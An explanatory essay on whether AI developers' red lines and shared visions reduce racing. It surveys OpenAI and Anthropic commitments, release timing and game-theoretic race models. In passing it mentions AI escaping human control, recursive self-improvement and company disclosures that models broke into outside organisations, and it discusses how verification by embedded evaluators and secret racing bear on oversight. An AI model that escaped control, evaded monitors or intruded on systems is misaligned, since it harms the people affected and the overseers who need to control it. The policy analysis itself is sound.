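# Do red lines and shared positive visions reduce racing among AI developers?

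## What are red lines, positive visions and racing, and how would less racing show?

A red line is a limit, publicly stated in advance, that an actor says it or others must not cross. A positive vision is a public description of the good outcome an actor wants from a technology, including the uses it welcomes. Companies and governments set out both for artificial intelligence (AI), partly in the hope of reducing racing, in which each developer hurries because its rivals might get ahead. In November 2025, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed that the leading laboratories agree on safety principles and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics", as Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. OpenAI also thought that visible benefits could help create a shared vision of life with AI.

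A year later, on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said they hope AI will "maximize human empowerment". They pointed to faster scientific discovery, new businesses and medical treatments. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gave up human control over the future. They added that every frontier developer (a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability) should be willing to make the same commitment. Much of this still lacks detail. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limits he wants a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

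### What a red line can limit

Red lines in AI fall on uses, on capabilities or on conduct in development.

A use restriction rules out certain applications of a system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude in response, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

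A limit on capabilities applies to what a system can do, whoever uses it. It is usually a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. Altman and Brockman proposed a series of thresholds, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability with perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests.

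A limit on conduct restricts how a developer works. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. The company wants the wait to help prevent recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human work.

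A company could honour every use restriction it has announced and still train its next model as fast as it can, because use restrictions govern what customers do with the product. Capability thresholds and limits on conduct can change a company's development schedule. A 14-day wait is also easy to define, whereas Altman and Brockman conceded that applying their thresholds would take some judgment.

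Outsiders also need verification, a way to check that a developer is keeping its word. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed embedded evaluators, people from an independent organisation who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic made this a unilateral commitment, a promise it would keep whatever its rivals did, whereas a conditional commitment binds a company only if its rivals do the same. Amodei's other proposals, such as common limits on the rate of progress, depend on coordination.

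### One company's vision and a shared one

In the same essay, Amodei described the future he hopes for, in which AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, speed up economic growth and revive democracy. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes a safer future as one in which power is spread widely instead of being held by a few companies, governments or individuals.

Rivals share a vision when they endorse the same outcome and would accept it whichever of them brought it about. Both companies hope for cures and prosperity, but each could believe that the good outcome depends on its own people getting there first, and then their similar hopes would give neither a reason to slow down. Existing statements partly meet the definition. Altman and Brockman want an industry in which many companies succeed. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, insisted that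 authoritarian states must not build AI first, which a Chinese developer could hardly endorse. Visions can also change. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promised to be open about changes to its principles and said it could imagine periods in which it would have to trade away some empowerment.

A list of acceptable uses falls between a positive vision and a red line. Suppose several developers published a list that included drug discovery, tutoring and defence against cyberattacks. The list would be part of a vision if they meant the items as examples of what AI is good for, but it would work as a red line if they meant that any other use needs special permission. Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, had something of both in mind when he urged the US House of Representatives to support norms that would create "a shared sense of valid and invalid approaches" to AI, with best practices for particular areas.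 He expected such conventions to become templates for law.

### Racing, and why speed does not prove it

A developer is racing when it moves faster, or with less care, than it would choose to if it had no rivals. Nobody can directly observe what it would have done without them.

Many specialists think racing is dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, in which the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their ratings. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states build and deploy AI rapidly to gain an advantage, and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. On average they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic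 harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as before. The researchers stress that these figures are averages of opinion. They also concern the harm racing might do, not how much racing goes on.

Fast progress does not measure racing either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, rose 90% faster from April 2024. The research institute noted that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. A company with no competitors would probably have sped up too once it had those methods. Similarly, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.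 METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Slow progress can also mislead, since a shortage of chips would slow even a developer that was racing as hard as it could.

### Signs that developers are racing less

The time between releases is the easiest sign to observe. In Epoch AI's table of models, 111 days separate Claude Opus 4.1 from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and the next three gaps in the Opus line are 73, 70 and 42 days. Shorter gaps may reflect competitive pressure, but they can also mean that a developer is releasing the same improvement in smaller pieces. Some of the Opus steps did become smaller. Opus 4.6 scored about six points above its predecessor on Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.7 less than one point and Opus 4.8 about two. Clusters of releases by different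 developers may be better evidence of racing. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all released major models between 13 and 24 November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, 5 February 2026. Coincidence could account for some of this, but such clusters should become rarer if developers pay less attention to one another.

A delay can set a developer back more when its competitors are close. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models after it, up to June 2026, and their median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Some of these changes were between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini and its GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of lead, however small. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 by half a point, although the uncertainty on each score was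 several points. Even so, a developer that pauses for two months has reason to expect a new model at the top when it returns. Companies have continued to overtake each other since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a different index.

Testing time before release is closer to what people worry about, but companies disclose far less about it. In one documented case, in February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might help someone make biological weapons. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team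 to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei described the decision as painful because of market pressure. If less than a week of testing was worth remarking on, the case suggests that Anthropic felt it had little time to spare, though a single case cannot show whether testing is getting longer or shorter.

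Longer pauses are another sign of less racing. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI reported that Amodei called the delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is nearly as long as the median lead in Epoch AI's count.

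When a company weakens a commitment and cites its rivals as the reason, it indicates how it would act with less competition, which outsiders cannot observe. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its promise to delay dangerous models, which now holds, as quoted by Axios, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". By its own account, then, Anthropic would delay in some circumstances if it were safely ahead and would carry on if it were not, which is close to a definition of racing. Citing rivals may also be an excuse, since a company that wants to drop a promise for other reasons can always point to its competitors.

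Rivals may also copy one another's safeguards. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would adopt them too, though according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he had not endorsed Amodei's plan in full. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". In the second of his essays, he wrote that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he wrote, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei is an interested party relying on memory, and he gives no record of practices that failed to spread.

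### Why cause is hard to show

Even if several of these signs improved after developers published red lines or a common vision, it would be hard to tell whether the statements were the cause.

There is no comparison group of similar developers whom the statements did not reach. The frontier developers are few, they read each other's announcements within hours, and governments and investors pressure all of them at once. If Amodei is right about the Race to the Top, the problem gets worse the better pledges work, because a successful pledge also changes the companies that would serve as the comparison.

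Companies that sign a pledge may also be the ones that would have been careful anyway. Suppose one company would test each model for eight weeks and another for four, with or without a pledge. If only the first company signs, signatories will test for twice as long as non-signatories, even though the pledge changed nothing. Companies' motives can also distort the comparison. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Anthropic therefore had a reason to make the call that was unrelated to safety, though this does not show that the call was insincere.

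Other events could also explain a pause. According to KTVU, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had broken into outside organisations. The pauses that autumn came soon after these disclosures, and a company alarmed by them might have paused even without an earlier promise.

A promise may also cost nothing. OpenAI's refusal to build superintelligence on the wrong terms will cost it money only if it becomes able to build such a system and judges that it could not keep people in control. Until then, an insincere company could make the same promise. Even when a company appears to make a sacrifice, the cost can be hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay, WPXI reported. The rise may have had other causes, but it hardly suggests that investors expected a heavy loss.

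### Three grades of evidence

One way to handle these difficulties is to grade evidence by how hard it is to explain away. The lowest grade is for things an actor has only said, such as OpenAI's statement on superintelligence. Altman's promise of embedded evaluators was also in this grade on the day he made it.

The middle grade covers cases where an actor did something that fits its statement. Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called "a real competitive cost". The pause is stronger evidence than a statement alone, but OpenAI estimated the cost itself, and the summer's incidents could explain the pause as well as any red line could. Anthropic's six-week delay also belongs in this grade, because Amodei announced it together with the principles it was supposed to demonstrate.

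The highest grade is for an actor that accepted a loss because of its commitment. The commitment has to predate the act and call for it. Outsiders should be able to see the loss, and no other motive should explain the act equally well. Anthropic's week of extra tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes fairly close, because the company already had a written policy for such a case, though the loss was small. Its refusal of military uses comes closer, since the Defense Department's response was public and plainly unwelcome. But even an act with such strong evidence behind it can leave the race unchanged. Axios reported that, hours after the department turned away from Claude, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

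## When does a red line change what a rival does?

A rival will respect a limit only if doing so serves its interests better than ignoring it, and that often depends on what the rival expects others to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to work out when respecting the limit is the better option.

### Two developers who can be careful or rush

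Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. Each can test its model carefully or rush it out. The table gives one developer's payoff in each case, on an arbitrary scale where more is better. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 | −1 |
| **Developer rushes** | 4 | 1 |

A developer that rushes while its rival is still testing captures the market and gets a payoff of 4, while the rival gets −1. The rival is in the position that *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes, where a company that pauses alone risks wasting years of effort and dropping out of the leading group, without making anyone safer. If both rush, neither gains a lead and each gets 1.

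A developer does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of −1 if the rival rushes. So both rush and get 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

### What a penalty changes

Suppose both developers announce a red line against rushing. Outsiders detect a violation with probability p, and the violator then loses L, perhaps through fines, lost customers or resignations. This lowers the average payoff from rushing by pL. If the rival is careful, rushing yields 4 − pL, which is less than the 3 from being careful once pL is above 1. If the rival rushes, rushing yields 1 − pL, which is less than the −1 from being careful only once pL is above 2.

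If outsiders have a 20% chance of detecting a violation and the loss is 4, pL is 0.8 and both developers still rush. If the chance is 50% and the loss is 3, pL is 1.5, and each developer does better by being careful if and only if the other is careful too. This is an assurance game, which can settle with both developers careful or both rushing, depending on what they expect of each other. If the chance of detection rises to 80% and the loss stays at 3, pL is 2.4, and each developer does better by being careful whatever the other does.

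When pL is between 1 and 2, a developer should be careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 2 − pL. This threshold is 50% when pL is 1.5 and 90% when pL is 1.1.

A bare declaration, which nobody checks and which carries no penalty if broken, has a pL of zero, so it changes nothing in the original game. It can matter only if something else has already made care worthwhile against a careful rival, so that each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In that case, a declaration that raised a rival's confidence in the developer's care from 40% to 60% could be enough to make the rival careful too. But the rival has reason to doubt the declaration, because a developer that plans to rush would also like to be believed. When pL is 1.5, that developer gets 2.5 if its rival is careful and −0.5 if its rival rushes.

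It also matters who faces the penalty. If one developer binds itself and its rival faces no penalty, the rival is still better off rushing, for a payoff of 4. But a rival whose own pL is 1.5 would respond to a credible unilateral commitment by being careful too, because it would no longer risk being the only careful developer.

Developers can avoid some of that worry with a conditional commitment. Suppose an agreement takes effect only if both sign, and then penalizes rushing with a pL of 2.4. If both sign, both are careful and get 3. If either refuses, both rush and get 1. Signing never leaves a developer worse off than refusing, and gains it 2 if the other signs too, even if it would never have slowed down alone. The penalty is still necessary, since without it both could sign and then rush.

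Changes to the other payoffs can partly replace the penalty. If the payoff for being careful alone were 0 instead of −1, a pL just above 1 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. If the payoff for rushing alone were only 2.5, perhaps because the developers had agreed to share the technology or cared less about which of them won, the game would be an assurance game even without a penalty. Making a mutual rush more frightening is less reliable. If its payoff were −2, each developer would rather be careful than rush against a rival that was rushing, but each would still hope that the other gave way first.

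### Hostility, the number of teams and information

Developers can be more or less careful, and they usually have more than one rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both features in an early model of the race. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

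A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with μ, because a large μ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

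| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity between two teams removes the danger in one case and reduces it in the others. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can have the opposite effect when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to about 1%.

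In the model, when every team can see every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety if the runner-up is close. Its level of safety equals the capability gap between them divided by e. Epoch AI found that leading AI models typically stay on top for about seven weeks, which suggests that the gap between developers may often be small enough for the leader to cut safety.

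These results depend heavily on teams choosing once and being unable to respond to one another. No team makes promises or checks whether others keep them. A team that kept to a higher safety level than its rivals would win less often, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why teams cut corners than for showing what a red line could do about it.

### When rivals can respond

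Real developers can speed up or slow down as they watch each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this at any moment. Each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of public preparation, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The further above it goes, the higher the risk can get. "Pacing" means staying level with the threshold, which carries no risk.

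A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss. A leader that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α. The results depend on how the risk of disaster compares with these two amounts. Fudenberg and Koh measure this risk with an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing risk does.

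- When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing.
- Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times no longer is, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In one example, with α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both firms would prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival continues to race gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. This small difference is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would join it at the threshold, the leader does better by slowing down.

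In the middle range, the prospect that a rival will respond by racing forever can keep a firm from speeding up, even though the model has no fines. A declared capability threshold could help by giving both firms the same definition of a breach. However, Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms can see exactly where the safety threshold is. Developers who disagreed about it might each believe that the other had broken the agreement. If safety is already far behind at the start, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the risk.

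The firms also count only their own lost profits, so they could race despite a risk that the public would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took wider losses into account. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing, though even very fast safety research does not rule out racing.

Fudenberg and Koh's results on secrecy differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, the firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, if the risk never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing survives only when the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who could reveal internal progress before release. Information helps here because a rival can act on it. In Armstrong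 and colleagues' model, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own safety. Reports on whether a rival is keeping an agreement could therefore help sustain it, while test scores that show how close the race is could make the race worse.

### One company's restraint and a common rule

The effect of one company acting alone is harder to judge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed.

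When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the other effects depend on whether the number of firms is above this threshold. UChicago Harris reported that when there are few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because firms can do more safety work.

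In the same model, if one company convincingly commits on its own to more safety work and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This result assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Rivals must also believe the commitment, so a promise that the company could quietly drop when a competitor caught up would not have this effect.

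Gan (2026) is less optimistic in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If one laboratory adopts the pace that is best for all of them together, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Their response depends on how the prize is divided, and they may not reinforce its restraint at all.

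In Gan's main example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that binds all three lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. Requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, without limiting its speed, reduces the chance only to 53.6%. On this view, a red line that limits pace could reduce the risk much more than one that requires more computing power for safety.

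The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to research. That choice partly determines how much competition matters in the results. Removing the contest closes over 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule in the main example, but 69% when the starting chance of catastrophe is 25%.

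*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) showed that competing firms may rush to deploy AI to gain the advantages of being first, but may also wait so that they can learn from a rival's experiments while the rival bears the risk. A red line would add little when firms are already waiting.

If a common rule works best, developers might agree to one voluntarily. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do well spread through a population. They found that punishing all risk-taking can lead to outcomes society does not want. They instead let developers choose whether to enter a binding agreement to act safely, under which other developers or an institution could penalise signatories who broke it. This led to socially beneficial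 outcomes in every scenario they considered of a short race to dominate a field.

This result supports voluntary pledges only if somebody punishes violations. In the two-developer game, pL must be high enough to make signatories keep their word. The result also applies to short races. In a long race, a developer might have time to sign, gain from its rivals' restraint and then leave the pledge.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

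*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, disputes the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it is confident its rival will hold back, so only penalties or changed payoffs will help. The essay models two sides that can each build superintelligence or pause. Winning is worth W and losing is worth −W. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides get D, a large negative number. If neither builds, both get zero.

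A side that builds while the other pauses expects (1 − q)W + qD. It does better to pause as well if this is below zero, which happens when q is above W/(W + |D|). This threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses. If the other side builds, building is better, because it gives an even chance of winning and the risk of losing control is the same either way. This makes it an assurance game, also called a stag hunt.

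The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is partly a reply to two writers it quotes. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable because each side would be too tempted to break out and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a side that held back would have no way to retaliate. He concluded that a pause makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

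The essay's algebra shows that Ash's 50% figure follows only if doom is no worse than winning is good, and that making defeat worse does not change the threshold. But even when a peaceful equilibrium exists, the sides may not reach it. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and q is 20%, a side should pause only if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that the other will pause. If q is 11%, just over the threshold, it needs to be about 90% confident. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout is then a serious one, and the essay acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

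The two sides may also disagree about q. A developer that puts the risk at 2% is still in a prisoner's dilemma on these payoffs, even if its rival puts it at 20%, and it will build regardless of what the rival does. Leaders also may not think doom is as bad, relative to winning, as these payoffs assume. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them from dying of old age, which would make winning worth far more to them. But the author noted in reply to another comment that if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause doom, pausing might be the only equilibrium over part of the range.

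Whether a red line changes what a rival does depends on how dangerous the rival believes the technology is and how much it expects to gain from winning the race. Developers could differ in these beliefs and so face different incentives. Evidence of danger that all of them accepted might do more to make a red line effective than a stronger promise from any one of them.

### Is racing rational if a worse rival might win?

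*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is against a country's own interests, even if one accepts much of what racing's supporters believe. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They then reduce the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste increases several dangers. AI might escape control, someone might use it to seize power, or a rival might start a war to stop it. Laws and institutions would have less time to adapt. Much safety research would also be less useful, because discovering that a system is dangerous helps little if competition keeps everyone from stopping work on it. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing yields 4 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 1 instead of 0 against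 one that races.

The game changes when they reduce the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3. They doubt that the winner would gain lasting dominance, because its lead might be too small and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint, so even a slightly larger prize would restore the dilemma. Their case against racing therefore relies heavily on doubts about dominance, which they admit are not conclusive. They also acknowledge that they may have understated the harm, since human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

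Supporters of racing can reply that, even if no one gains lasting dominance, holding back lets the worse contender win if a careless or authoritarian rival is going to build the technology anyway. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he insists that authoritarian states must not build it first.

In the essay's model, with q still at 20% and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a side needs to be 44% confident that its rival will pause before pausing is the better choice. That threshold rises to about 62% if losing to an authoritarian rival is three times as bad as winning is good. It rises to 67% if losing is only as bad as winning is good, but the rival is careless and would lose control half the time. In both cases, pausing is still better than racing if the rival will really pause. The reply is therefore a strong reason to want proof of the rival's restraint, but it gives little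 reason to reject a verified agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing can be self-fulfilling, because it persuades the rival that it has to race too. In 2025 they argued that a real race had not yet begun, partly because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. Some of that may be out of date, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American developer that cites China as a reason to hurry may be pushing China to race.

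Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would rather change the rival's choice through agreements that outsiders can verify and enforce. Because the temptation to cheat could be great, they think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to cover even small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but concede that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough.

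## Does a vision of a good outcome calm a race or raise the prize?

Developers may also slow down, even with no penalty for racing, because they want something that haste would put at risk. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gave a similar reason for describing a good future in detail. He thought fear would not motivate people enough, and that they needed "some positive-sum outcome where everyone is better off" to set aside their squabbles.

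Such a vision could make developers put a higher value on an outcome they reach safely together. It could also make coming second less bad for a developer that expects a share of the benefits. Rivals with a common aim might also count each other's successes as partly their own, which amounts to low enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the same vision can make winning look more valuable. Money and talent may go to the company that describes the future most convincingly, and a company that expects to cure diseases can present every month of delay as lives lost.

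Amodei had been wary of talking about AI's benefits. He worried that doing so would make AI companies sound like propagandists, and he disliked leaders who talk as if it were their mission to bring about the future single-handedly. He also thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, so talking about risks would make more difference.

### Adding a vision to the two-developer game

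In the same two-developer game, without a penalty, suppose a vision adds v to each developer's payoff when both are careful, and w to a developer's payoff from rushing alone.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 3 + v | −1 |
| **Developer rushes** | 4 + w | 1 |

Against a careful rival, a developer gets 3 + v by being careful and 4 + w by rushing, so being careful is better only if v exceeds w by more than 1. A vision that raises both payoffs equally leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. For example, if developers expect AI to cure cancer whether or not they are careful, v and w might both be 5. Each would then rush, because rushing yields 9 and being careful yields 8. A vision is more likely to slow developers who believe that rushing could prevent the outcome they hope for.

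Even if v is large enough, both developers may keep rushing, because a developer whose rival rushes gets 1 by rushing too and −1 by being careful. A developer should be careful only if it thinks the chance of its rival being careful is above 2/(1 + v − w). If v is 3 and w is 1, this threshold is 67%. To lower it to 20%, v would have to exceed w by 9.

What the loser gets also matters. With v at 3 and w at 1, if the payoff for being careful alone rises from −1 to 0 because the winner will share, the threshold falls from 67% to 50%. If that payoff instead drops to −4 because losing looks worse, the threshold rises to 83%. A real vision's effect on a race therefore depends on whether its benefits require care, whom it includes and what it offers the loser.

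### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In 2018, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit, it made an unusually direct attempt to make losing acceptable. It worried in its Charter that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone.

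A rival that believed this promise had less reason to fear OpenAI and a reason to take safety seriously, since only a safety-conscious project would get the help. But the project also had to be ahead, so the promise also gave rivals a reason to move fast. The Charter named no outside judge of which rivals qualified. Until one did, the Charter committed OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy work and safety advocacy would not give it enough influence.

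The promise suits a race with one clear leader. If leads last only weeks, as Epoch AI found, several companies could come within two years of AGI at about the same time, and it would be hard to decide which one the others should help.

Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI's April 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside. The company instead expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company may not have formally withdrawn its promise to step aside, but a rival could hardly rely on it.

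OpenAI's new principles also show how a vision can justify haste. They attribute the company's purchases of "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to its belief in universal prosperity. Making AI available to everyone may well require plentiful computing power. But that computing power also lets a company train larger models sooner, and a competitor that sees the purchases has to prepare for that.

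Altman has recognised that the prize itself is a problem. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, by which he meant the philosophy of "being the one to control AGI", according to PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*. He proposed sharing the technology broadly so that, as Desmarais quoted him, "no one" has the ring. In the game, this is an attempt to reduce w. Sharing only access to finished models may not reduce w much, because the company would still control the next model and keep most of the profits.

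### A coalition that wins first and shares afterwards

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off if they "give up competing with democracies" and accept the same bargain.

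This offers the loser a good deal, but only after the coalition has gained the advantage, and the coalition has to hurry to gain it. The loser must also accept military inferiority. An authoritarian government might expect worse, since Amodei hoped AI could help dissidents in ways dictators could not block. China's leaders could read this as a plan to remove them. Their citizens might gain a great deal from such a future, but the leaders decide how fast China builds. For them, the payoff for being careful alone could be far below −1.

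In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests. He reported that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". If the Chinese government hears those names, they will probably influence it more than the offer to share.

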